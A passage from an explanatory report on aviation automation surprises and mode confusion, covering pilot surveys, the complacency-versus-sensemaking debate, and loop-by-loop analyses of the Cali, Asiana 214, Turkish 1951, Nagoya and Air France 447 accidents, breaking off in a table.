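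Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. This produced many mismatches, but they stopped mattering once the autopilot had a light to show whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. The pilot might still hold a wrong belief between actions, but would correct it before doing anything that depended on it. This result relies on the strong assumption that the pilot always checks the light.

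Rushby did not know whether the simplified autopilot matched a real MD-88, and the method leaves out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right mental model under pressure. The method shows that a design can mislead a reasonable pilot, but does not estimate how often it will. It also depends on choosing a mental model that real pilots might have.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, provide some support for Rushby's choice. They gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events and asked for possible causes. In one, a controller assigns a new altitude just as the autopilot begins to level off. The pilot enters it, but the aircraft keeps climbing and never levels off. Of the 89 pilots who answered, 44 gave only acceptable explanations, 37 gave no acceptable ones, and 8 gave a mixture. So about half could not reliably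 explain an event much like the one on the MD-88, even at a desk. Some were asked about equipment unlike their own, which may have made the question harder.

Results for other events varied widely. 83 percent of pilots gave only acceptable explanations for an aircraft overshooting the radio beam that leads to the runway. A pilot flying by hand could overshoot in the same way, so explaining the event took little special knowledge. The figure was 21 percent for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits, where the computer's calculations are hidden. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who would do well.

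### How often crews lose track

The best-known early figures come from a questionnaire that Sarter and Woods sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, one of three methods they used to study pilots of that aircraft. It asked for examples of surprises and of modes the pilots did not understand, and 135 replied. Their ratings were broadly similar to those in an earlier study by Earl Wiener, in which about 55 percent of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. The largest group of reports, 63, concerned the vertical navigation modes, and 38 of those were about how the system calculated and flew its path. Another 54 concerned data that the computer would not accept, often because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Because only 15 percent of the pilots replied, the sample may overrepresent those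 who had surprises or confusion to report.

They also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft, across 15 training sessions. The pilots soon mastered routine tasks, but even late in training many did not understand how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe what the autothrottle did during a normal takeoff but could not work out what this meant for an abandoned takeoff.

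For the third study, 20 pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on the line, with an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around problems from the earlier studies and asked questions along the way. Most pilots handled routine tasks well, but did much worse on these:

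| Task | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, including disconnecting the autothrottle | 4 |
| Predict both main mode indications during takeoff | 5 |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways of leaving approach mode once it is following the runway's radio beams | 3 |

If a pilot abandons a takeoff below 64 knots and pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers will move forward again because the autothrottle is still advancing them. One of the four pilots who gave the right answer knew the procedure but not the reason for it.

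Pilots in the study also made simple mode errors. They entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would follow it, then wondered why the aircraft did not respond. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience evidently helped pilots avoid this error, but it did much less to improve their understanding of rare situations. Some participants said afterwards that they had never realised they had these gaps in their knowledge, which suggests that the questionnaire had understated the problem.

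These results show gaps in pilots' knowledge, but they cannot establish how often pilots make errors in normal flying. The researchers chose situations they expected to cause trouble, and in several answers pilots described what they would do. A pilot who forgot the autothrottle in conversation might remember it when they felt the levers move.

Rosenkrans describes a 1995 simulator experiment that tested attention more directly. The researchers induced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and the display showed each one normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended path.

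Rosenkrans also quotes a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, who found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of the mode changes shown on the main display, even though a green box briefly surrounds each new mode. A pilot who misses the box may still have the right mode in mind, because many changes, such as the one at the end of a climb, are expected. But the figure shows that crews cannot depend on the display to alert them to changes they do not expect.

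Trippe and Mauro searched a confidential US reporting system for airline pilots' 2012 reports about automation and found 234 surprises among 558 reports. In 149 of the surprises (64 percent), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed anything. This fits Woods and Sarter's observation that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays. In 63 percent of the cases where an aircraft went off course, a controller noticed before the pilots.

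Only 10 of the 234 reports (4 percent) described an unexpected mode change as the surprise itself, and 11 described an autopilot disconnecting. The 4 percent doesn't measure how many surprises involved mode confusion, because Trippe and Mauro sorted the reports by what surprised the crew. If a mode changed unnoticed and the aircraft then missed its altitude, the report counted as an altitude deviation. The reports are also voluntary, so they leave out flights on which nobody noticed a problem or chose to report one.

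More than half of the surprises occurred during arrival and approach, compared with 13 percent in cruise. Trippe and Mauro could identify the trigger in 213 cases, and in 140 of those the pilots had made an error in operating the automation. In 73 of the 140, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Late changes from controllers thus appear to be a common contributor to surprises, even when the immediate cause is a pilot's wrong entry.

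### Complacency or sensemaking

These findings don't settle why crews lose track. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts two accounts. One compares the individual pilot's thinking with a standard for how pilots should monitor. Its typical explanation is complacency, where the pilot trusts the automation too much and stops checking it because it nearly always works. The other treats a surprise as a breakdown in sensemaking, the process by which people and their equipment form a workable picture of what is going on. That picture depends on the displays, the pilots' training and what they tell each other, and sensemaking can fail even when everyone is paying attention.

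Some evidence supports the complacency account. Pilots do miss annunciations in plain view, and a pilot who read every one would avoid many surprises. According to Rosenkrans, the main US airline association made deliberate scanning of the mode display its key recommendation. Woltjer and colleagues' scheme also makes watching the aircraft part of the pilots' job, so a crew that neglects it has not done part of its job.

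But complacency does not seem to explain several of the results. The MD-88 captain was busy adjusting the climb, and the mode changed too late for any check to prevent the error. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed during the approach. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display from which the indications had vanished. Many of the 20 pilots also could not predict the automation's behaviour when asked, which is hard to blame on a lack of vigilance. Sarter and Woods (2000) likewise argue in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* that poor mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem.

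Dekker's example is an accident in which culture, faulty mental models and old equipment combined. The crew had no training, written guidance or documentation that would have prepared them, and were unlikely to have met the problem in service. Telling them to monitor more carefully would not have told them what to look for. This is a strong argument against blaming the crew for inattention, but a single accident, chosen because nobody was prepared for it, cannot show how often lack of preparation is the explanation.

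The two accounts also overlap. A faulty mental model belongs to an individual pilot, even if poor training or an obscure display produced it. A pilot may also check the display less often because it has seldom been informative, in which case the design is part of the cause.

In surveys, such as the field survey de Boer and Dekker used to compare the two accounts in 2017, researchers can ask pilots what they were doing before a surprise, how they discovered it and whether they understood it afterwards. The answers cannot establish whether a more attentive crew would have avoided the surprise. Pilots may also explain a surprise incorrectly, as the MD-88 captain presumably would have by reporting that the capture failed to arm. Simulators allow a better comparison because researchers can put different crews in the same situation and vary either the display or the instructions to monitor it.

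If complacency is the main problem, airlines and manufacturers should train pilots to check the display and call out every change. The sensemaking account favours changing what the crew has to work with. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a system with only seven modes, whose labels would describe the aircraft's path in words such as "CLIMB". FAA guidance also suggests an alert that sounds when the autopilot is working unusually hard to hold the aircraft steady. Pilots could then take over before the autopilot disconnects, with some idea of what is wrong.

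## Autopilot and flight management accidents: Cali, Asiana 214, Turkish 1951 and Nagoya

Real accidents are a harder test of the five kinds of breakdown between loops than examples invented to fit them, because investigators record what the pilots said, what the displays showed and how the aircraft moved, often to the second. Four accidents each centre on one kind: a wrong target at Cali in 1995, an unnoticed change in what the automation controlled on Asiana 214 in 2013, false data on Turkish 1951 in 2009, and pilots and autopilot working against each other at Nagoya in 1994. The fifth kind, the unexplained handover, is central to Air France 447.

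These cases are famous partly because they illustrate automation problems so well, so they can't show how common each kind of problem is. They are still useful for testing whether the layered model helps an investigator find a fact or remedy that the official finding leaves out or passes over quickly, or only gives the finding another name.

### Cali: the wrong beacon

American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, on the night of December 20, 1995. The airport lies in a long, narrow valley with mountains of up to 14,000 feet on either side. The airport had no approach radar, so the controller knew the aircraft's position only from the pilots' reports. According to Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, the Boeing 757 had left Miami almost two hours late and the captain wanted to make up time.

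The crew expected to fly past the airport and land towards the north. Five minutes before the crash, the controller offered them runway 19, which they could reach by flying straight ahead. They accepted after a four-second exchange in which the first officer, who was flying, said they would "have to scramble to get down". The new approach began at a radio beacon called Tulua and led to another, Rozo, close to the runway. But Tulua was no longer on their map, because a minute earlier the captain had set the flight management system to fly directly to Cali, which deleted every waypoint on the way.

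The captain asked to fly directly to Rozo, and the controller agreed. The chart labelled Rozo as R. One of the pilots typed R into the computer, got a list of 12 beacons with the nearest first, and selected the top one, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, 132 miles to the east-northeast. Rozo was not on the list. Colombia had given both beacons the identifier R, but the database could not hold two entries under one name, so its supplier had kept R for Romeo, the beacon near the larger city, and stored Rozo as ROZO.

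The aircraft turned left towards Bogotá and kept descending. The loops were then doing the following:

| Loop | Who or what ran it | What it was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Both pilots | Aiming for runway 19, a choice they never reconsidered |
| Monitoring | Both pilots | Trying to work out their position and find Tulua, which was behind them |
| Regulating | The pilots, through the flight management system | Holding a course to Romeo and a descent towards the cleared 5,000 feet |
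| Tracking | The autopilot | Following both accurately |

The pilots could have caught the error before the aircraft turned. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line on the map pointed off the display to the east-northeast. The airline required a pilot to verify such an entry and get the other pilot's agreement before executing it, but the pilot who made this entry did neither. The aircraft then flew roughly at right angles to its proper course for about a minute.

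The pilots noticed that something was wrong. The first officer asked "where are we?" more than two and a half minutes before impact. They kept looking for Tulua in the computer, which did not show clearly that they had already passed it. Then they turned right to get back in line with the runway, but they were now so far east that a mountain was in the way. The ground proximity warning sounded about 13 seconds before the end of the voice recording. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

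Aeronautica Civil gave four probable causes, all concerning the crew. The pilots planned and flew the approach badly, did not abandon it, lost track of their position and the terrain, and did not go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. The report lists the deleted waypoints and the difference between the chart and the database as contributing factors. It also says that the airline had used a similar accident near Kathmandu in training to warn more than 95 percent of its pilots about relying on a confusing computer. This crew had probably received that warning, so the warning alone was not enough.

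The R entry is plainly a wrong target, but that label explains less than the official report does. The model also describes the failure to abandon the approach as doubts in the monitoring loop that never led the crew to change its goal, which restates the official report's second probable cause.

The model is more useful on the descent. The crew had separate targets for course and altitude, and 5,000 feet was a safe altitude only on the published course down the valley. Once the course was wrong, the altitude target was wrong too, although nobody had changed it. The pilots questioned the course several times but never mentioned the descent. The official report criticises them for continuing to descend. Since the safe altitude depended on the course, a more specific rule is that a crew in doubt about its course should stop descending before it works out where it is. When the first officer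 asked where they were, the aircraft was still above 10,000 feet. Levelling off then would have carried it over the ridge it hit at 8,900 feet, though not over every mountain nearby.

The speed brakes, which the crew had extended to descend faster, also hampered the escape. After the warning, the first officer applied full power and raised the nose, but neither pilot retracted the speed brakes. An initial study estimated that if they had done so one second into the manoeuvre, the aircraft could have been climbing 150 feet above the point where it hit. The crew's goal had changed from descending to climbing, but this change did not lead to an instruction to retract the speed brakes. This is a missing message, which the list of five kinds leaves out.

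### Asiana 214: a target speed that nothing was holding

At Cali the automation carried out what the crew had entered. On Asiana Airlines Flight 214, the pilots entered the right speed, but the autothrottle had already stopped controlling speed. The Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent themselves. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) summarises the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, with 33.5 hours of airline flights in it, all of which had used the radio beams for the approach. The pilot monitoring was instructing for the first time, and a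 third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

A controller had told the crew of Asiana 214 to keep 180 knots until they were five miles from the airport, and they had let the aircraft drift above its descent path. With 5.4 nautical miles to go, it was 450 feet too high. The pilot flying set 3,000 feet in the altitude window, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, and then selected Flight Level Change to descend faster. That mode takes the aircraft towards the altitude in the window. Because the aircraft was already below 3,000 feet, the thrust levers moved forward and the nose rose.

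The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. Pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which its motors disengage and the thrust stays wherever the pilot leaves the levers. Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that Boeing created this mode for flexibility, because pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. The display showed the change to HOLD, but none of the three pilots noticed, as is common with unexpected mode changes.

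Less than two minutes remained. The times in this table come from AIN, an aviation news service, and the rest from Lacagnina:

| Height | Airspeed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 feet | 165 knots | The pilot monitoring said "speed", and the pilot flying selected 137 knots |
| 500 feet | 137 knots | The speed matched its target, with the thrust levers still at idle |
| 219 feet | About 130 knots | All four guidance lights beside the runway were red, meaning too low |
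| Not given | 120 knots | A low-speed alert sounded, about 11 seconds before impact |
| About 90 feet | 114 knots | The pilot monitoring said "speed" and pushed the levers forward, about 7 seconds before impact |
| 39 feet | 103 knots | The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated |

The 90-foot height comes from NTSB slides, which give the speed at that point as 110 knots. The small difference does not affect the explanation.

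The pilot flying was controlling the flight path by hand and thought the autothrottle was holding the speed. In later interviews, the pilot said the autothrottle was "always working". Other Asiana pilots and instructors misunderstood the system in similar ways, and Boeing's manuals and the airline's training explained it poorly. When the pilot selected 137 knots, the number appeared on the panel as usual, but neither the pilots nor the automation was keeping the aircraft at that speed.

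The crew nearly restored speed control by accident. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots if both flight directors had been off at the same moment. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then turning one back on, but on this flight at least one was always on.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives a probable cause with four parts: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately and abandoned the landing too late. Contributing factors include the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, their poor documentation, and fatigue.

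"Unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" already describes well how a lower loop changed what it controlled, so the layered model adds nothing to that description. But the NTSB refers to mode error in general, and separating the surprises helps to explain the sequence. When the aircraft began to climb, the pilot knew which mode was active but misunderstood what it would do. The pilot noticed this automation surprise at once and corrected the climb, but the correction caused an indirect mode change that nobody noticed, which led to mode confusion.

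At 500 feet the speed was exactly on target, so checking it alone would have shown no error. But the engines were at 24 percent of their rated fan speed, when about 56 percent would have been appropriate. The NTSB treats this as one of the signs that the approach was unstable and that the crew should have abandoned it. Under the model, the low thrust was also the clearest sign that nothing was controlling the speed, because an autothrottle holding 137 knots would have been adding power by then. After disconnecting part of the automation, a crew could ask what is now holding the speed, and check both the thrust and the speed to find out.

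### Turkish 1951: landing thrust at 2,000 feet

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 had lost speed in a similar way four years earlier, but its pilots had not moved the thrust levers. The Boeing 737-800 stalled and crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam on February 25, 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

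A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The aircraft had two, and the left one was reading minus 8 feet. The autothrottle normally took its height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left system detected its own error, which it did not. The autothrottle is designed to idle the engines for touchdown when the measured height falls below 27 feet and the flaps are out for landing. It did so as the aircraft left 2,000 feet, according to a diagram in AeroSafety World (2010).

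The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working, and continued to follow the radio beam down to the runway. With the engines at idle the aircraft slowed, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain lift. Each system behaved correctly for the height it received, but the autothrottle had reduced thrust for landing while the autopilot was still flying the approach.

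The crew planned an ordinary landing, with the first officer flying under the captain's supervision and a third pilot watching. Controllers had brought them in high and close to the runway, the Flight Safety Foundation reports, so they had to descend to the glide slope beam from above. The Dutch investigators concluded that this approach hid the change of mode, because idle thrust is normal in such a descent, and that it added to the crew's workload, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The crew had also tried to engage the second autopilot, since the airline trained its pilots to use both on an approach, but it would not engage and the first one disconnected.

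The pilots' displays could have revealed the problem. The captain's showed a height of minus 8 feet, while the first officer's showed the correct height, and both showed RETARD as the thrust mode. But Dekker, in a human factors report on the accident, points out that no autothrottle indication was unique to the landing mode, and that no light or warning alerted the crew to the altimeter fault. The crew had noticed problems with the left altimeter earlier in the descent, but the Safety Board says they could not have known that the autothrottle was using its reading, because neither their manuals nor their training covered this.

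The speed was easier to interpret. It fell below the selected 144 knots at a height of 750 feet, and at 126 knots the frame around the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. The pilots were still completing the landing checklist and did not react until the stick shaker activated at 460 feet.

A prompt recovery could still have saved the aircraft. The first officer pushed the control column and thrust levers forward, but the captain took over, which probably interrupted the lever movement. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. The captain disconnected it but did not immediately add power. The levers were fully forward nine seconds after the warning began, but the aircraft had already stalled at about 350 feet.

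The Dutch Safety Board attributed the loss of speed to the altimeter fault, and the stall to poor monitoring and an incorrect recovery. It also criticised the crew for continuing below 1,000 feet before completing their preparations. In 2004 Boeing had added a warning to a guide that crews and maintenance staff consult before departure: if a radio altimeter was inoperative, they should not use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. The Board criticised Boeing for not giving pilots this information too. Boeing replied that an in-flight checklist has to start from a failure the crew can recognise, and here there was no alert.

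The layered model helps explain why the approach looked normal for so long. The autopilot raised the nose to keep the aircraft on its path while the speed fell, which illustrates Bainbridge's point that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Describing the accident as a lower loop acting on false data only repeats the first half of the official finding. The accident also put two automated systems in conflict, so the fourth kind of breakdown has to cover conflicts between any two controllers.

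The recovery failed in a different way, because a pilot and the autothrottle were moving the thrust levers in opposite directions. The official report describes this clearly, but its short statement of the cause mentions only a recovery procedure that the crew did not carry out correctly, which emphasizes the pilots' technique. The sequence also suggests two equipment changes that don't depend on the crew noticing anything sooner. The autothrottle could compare the two altimeters before idling the engines, and it could stop moving the levers when a pilot pushes them forward during a stall warning.

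### Nagoya: pushing down while the autopilot trimmed up

China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya in good weather on the evening of April 26, 1994. The first officer was flying by hand with the autothrottle on and, while controlling the thrust, accidentally operated the go-around lever, which pilots use to tell the automation that they want to abandon the landing and climb. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots operate it with the same finger movement they use to grip the knob.

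Two control surfaces on the tail matter here. The horizontal stabiliser is the large surface that sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. The elevators are smaller surfaces hinged to its rear edge, which the pilot moves by pushing or pulling the control column. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so the stabiliser has more effect for each degree of movement. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, gives this sequence, counted in seconds from the accidental go-around:

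1. At 0 seconds and about 1,070 feet, the thrust increased and the aircraft began to rise above its path. The first officer pushed the column forward.
2. At 5 seconds the captain told the first officer what had happened, and then said to "disengage it".
3. At 13 seconds one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, which joined in go-around mode. Investigators could not establish who did it or why, though they thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the normal path.
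4. Over the next 18 seconds or so, the autopilot moved the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The first officer kept pushing, on the captain's instructions.
5. At 25 and again at 40 seconds, the captain said that the aircraft was in go-around mode.
6. At 44 seconds the first officer disconnected the autopilots. The stabiliser stayed at 12.3 degrees, and the first officer reported still being unable to push the nose down.
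7. At 52 seconds and about 570 feet, an automatic protection against stalling added full thrust. The engines of this aircraft pitch the nose up when their thrust increases.
8. At 58 seconds the captain took over and pushed the column fully forward, but the aircraft began to climb. At 66 seconds the captain gave up the landing and increased the thrust again.
9. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground at about 100 seconds, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

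In the regulating and tracking loops, the crew's target was a descent to the runway, while the autopilot's was a climb. They acted through different control surfaces, and for a while their effects cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then, as the first officer reduced thrust, started to descend towards its proper path, so pushing the control column seemed to work. The first officer also pressed the trim switch three times, but the switch had no effect while the autopilot was on.

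The mode display correctly showed the go-around from the start. The unusual force needed on the column was another clue, but the first officer did not tell the captain about it until after disconnecting the autopilots. The captain could not feel that force and was looking outside to judge the approach. Nothing adequately alerted either pilot to the stabiliser's movement.

Learmount, in *Flight International*, infers from the crew's actions that they did not realise that go-around mode was active, but the captain announced the mode twice while the autopilots were on. The captain may have thought that the first officer had since left the mode, or that a pilot could safely push against the autopilot, as experience of the Boeing 747 might have suggested. To leave go-around mode, the pilot had to choose other lateral and vertical modes before pressing the button for landing mode. The investigators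 believed that the crew had used only the landing button. The captain therefore knew that the mode had been engaged but did not know what it was doing to the trim, and the first officer apparently did not know how to leave it.

The autopilot stayed engaged partly because of certification rules. Learmount explains that in other modes, enough force on the column would have disconnected it. European regulators had required an exception for go-around mode. Crews might need that mode at the last moment of an automatic landing in fog, and the regulators did not want pilots to interfere with it except by deliberately disconnecting the autopilot. They dropped the requirement in March 1996 because of the accident.

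In its formal statement of causes, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission describes the crew pushing against the autopilot, the stabiliser moving to its nose-up limit, and the crew continuing the approach unaware of the abnormal trim. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reports that the commission faulted the design of the flight control computers as well as the crew and their training. The aircraft's manual warned against overriding the autopilot in this mode, but the investigators found the manual hard for pilots to understand.

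Nagoya matches its kind of breakdown, the fourth, more closely than the other cases match theirs. The model also adds least here, because the conflict was clear enough that investigators identified it and regulators removed its main cause without needing the four-loop model.

The model makes it easier to see that disconnecting an autopilot stops it from acting but does not undo what it has already done. The first officer got back control of an aircraft whose trim had changed by seven degrees, with no message about the change. This was a poor handover as well as a conflict, and it came after the crew had switched the automation off, as most people would recommend. A design that only makes disconnection easier would therefore still leave a danger if the conflict had lasted long enough. The pilot would also need to know the state of the trim when taking over.

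The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, are a harder case. On both flights a faulty angle-of-attack sensor triggered a function called MCAS, which repeatedly moved the stabiliser to push the nose down while the pilots pulled it up. The model can easily classify this as false data followed by a conflict over one variable. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. They could not have been mistaken about whether it was active, so "mode confusion" describes their situation badly. Rushby's comparison of two state machines still applies, because the pilots' model lacked something they needed to predict the aircraft's behaviour. Boeing told airlines about MCAS before the second accident, so ignorance of its existence cannot explain both crashes in the same way. The model's four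 loops are also drawn around the flight deck, so an analyst would have to widen the system boundary to include Boeing's decision, long before either flight, not to tell the pilots.

### Did the crews simply fail to watch their airspeed?

A pilot might find this analysis too elaborate for Asiana 214 and Turkish 1951. Both aircraft became dangerously slow with three pilots in the cockpit and the airspeed displayed throughout. Checking airspeed on approach is among the most basic things a pilot learns, and doing so in the last stage of either approach, then adding thrust, would probably have prevented the accident. Both official investigations list inadequate airspeed monitoring among the causes.

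This objection is correct about those two flights, and the model is no reason to excuse the crews, whose job included watching the speed whatever the autothrottle was doing. The objection does not apply to the other two accidents. The 757 at Cali hit a mountain because it was off course. At Nagoya, the loss of speed was mostly a result of the pitch problem, and the first officer added some thrust as the speed fell.

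Even for the two slow approaches, "failed to watch" is an incomplete explanation, because the crews had little time to notice the problem. Both needed to slow down for landing, so a falling speed became a warning only when it dropped below the target, at about 500 feet on Asiana 214 and 750 feet on Turkish 1951. Judging from distance and speed, the Asiana crew then had about 25 seconds until the low-speed alert and a little over half a minute until the seawall. Assuming a normal rate of descent, the Turkish crew had roughly 25 seconds until the stick shaker. By these estimates, a crew could check the speed, see a good value and be in trouble less than half a minute later, though an attentive crew still had time to look again.

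The Asiana crew did pay some attention to speed. At 1,300 feet the pilot monitoring mentioned it, and the pilot flying selected 137 knots. That would have been enough if the autothrottle had been in its speed mode, but it was in HOLD and did not act on the new target. More regular monitoring would have given the crew another chance to notice this. If they had understood HOLD better, their first response would have been effective.

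The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. By expectancy, it means the pilots assumed the autothrottle would hold the speed, as it had on almost every other approach. This explanation is also plausible for the Turkish crew, although all three pilots died and could not be interviewed. Expectancy is also hard to distinguish from complacency.

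Some of the evidence favours the objection. The NTSB thought that the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if Asiana had given him more practice at flying the 777 by hand. The airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and the Board recommended more manual flying. On this view, part of the remedy is to restore an old habit. The Board also made recommendations about the equipment, including a low-speed alert that takes account of height and engine response as well as speed. The 777's existing alert was designed to prevent a stall in cruise, where the crew has thousands of feet to recover. It came too late on this approach because the engines need several seconds to deliver power from idle.

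The Nagoya accident prompted the FAA to review how crews work with modern flight decks. Learmount reports that the review described 24 accidents and serious incidents in which automation or its effects on pilots had been significant. The reviewers chose the cases for that reason, so the number doesn't show how often such events occur. But the cases involved different airlines, manufacturers and generations of aircraft, so a few careless crews are unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

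## Air France 447, loop by loop

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009. Less than four hours later its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and 4 minutes and 23 seconds after that it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took 22 months to find the wreck, 3,900 metres down, and then recovered both flight recorders. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents. Times here, as in the report, are in UTC.

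### The last minutes of the cruise

The flight had three pilots so that they could take turns to rest. At about 2:00 the captain left the cockpit. One copilot took the left seat as pilot monitoring, and the other was flying from the right seat. The captain had implicitly left the pilot flying in charge, although he had only 807 hours on the type, compared with the pilot monitoring's 4,479.

The aircraft was at 35,000 feet and entering the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of storms near the equator. The pilot flying kept raising the idea of climbing above the cloud, but the air was too warm for the aircraft to go much higher. The captain didn't adopt this plan or give the copilots another. At about 2:08 the pilot monitoring suggested going slightly left. The crew turned 12 degrees and slowed to about Mach 0.80, or 80 percent of the speed of sound.

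At this point the copilots were deciding how to get past the weather, while the autopilot and autothrust held heading, altitude and speed. Neither copilot mentioned that ice crystals could block the speed probes, although other crews had reported this and Air France had told its pilots about some of the incidents.

### Forty-six seconds by hand

An airliner calculates its airspeed from the pressure of the air entering forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The A330 has three, normally one for each pilot's display and one for a standby instrument. The probes are heated, but at high altitude ice crystals can collect inside faster than the heating clears them. The measured pressure then drops, and the speed reading drops with it, usually for a minute or two.

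At 2:10:05 the first airspeed readings dropped sharply and the autopilot disconnected, sounding its alarm. The flight control computers changed from normal to alternate law, so they would no longer prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. A few seconds later the autothrust disconnected, and the thrust froze at its current value. Because the crew had just slowed down, the engines were at 84 percent of their rated fan speed, but level flight needed about 95 percent.

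The pilot flying said "I have the controls". The aircraft had begun to roll to the right in a gust, and the pilot flying fought the roll with stick movements almost from stop to stop, while also pulling back. In about ten seconds the nose rose from about 2.5 degrees above the horizon, its pitch in the cruise, to 11 degrees.

False data may have prompted this pull. The computers use the measured speed to correct their altitude reading, so when the measured speed fell sharply, the altitude shown to the pilot flying dropped by about 330 feet, and the display may also have shown a descent. The BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have been trying to return to the cruising altitude, though most of the displayed loss was false.

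A stall warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time, and the pilot monitoring asked, "What is that?" At 2:10:16 he said "we've lost the speeds" and then read out failure messages in a disorganized way. Meanwhile, the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and concentrated on the flight path for about 12 seconds, telling the pilot flying to watch the speed and descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose part of the way. At about 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of incorrect readings, the left display again showed the correct speed, which was 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. By 2:10:49 the nose was at about 6 degrees and roll was under control. Although the aircraft was above 37,000 feet and still climbing, the BEA judged the pilot monitoring's instructions imprecise but sufficient for the short term.

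The pilot monitoring then went back to diagnosing the failure and switched the pilot flying's display to the third speed source. The original source was about to recover and the third was still wrong, so the switch, though meant to help, kept a false speed on the display longer. The pilot monitoring next prioritized calling the captain back.

### The stall and the captain's return

At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and raised the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees, and began to fall. Over about a minute the horizontal stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, and it stayed there for the rest of the flight. The flight control computers were following the pilot's own nose-up commands, whereas at Nagoya an autopilot had moved the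 stabiliser against the pilot's commands.

About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays correctly showed 185 knots. The original failure had lasted about a minute, and more than three minutes of flight remained. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning or the shaking of the aircraft that went with it. At 2:11:37 the pilot monitoring took over the controls, and the pilot flying took them back almost immediately without announcing it.

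The captain returned at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at some 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose still up and an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. Within seconds the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped. The copilots told the captain that they had lost control and had tried everything. The captain had not seen the climb, and the displayed altitude was close to what it had been before the rest break.

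At about this time the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. These actions would be reasonable in an aircraft flying too fast. At about 2:12:17 the pilot flying lowered the nose, the speed readings returned, and the stall warning started again. Near 10,000 feet both copilots were moving their sticks at once. The recording ended at 2:14:28 with the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet per minute and its nose 16 degrees up.

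The four loops changed hands as follows:

| Period | Targeting | Monitoring | Regulating | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:05 | Both copilots, continuing to Paris | Both copilots, planning a way past the storms | The copilots, setting heading and speed | Autopilot and autothrust |
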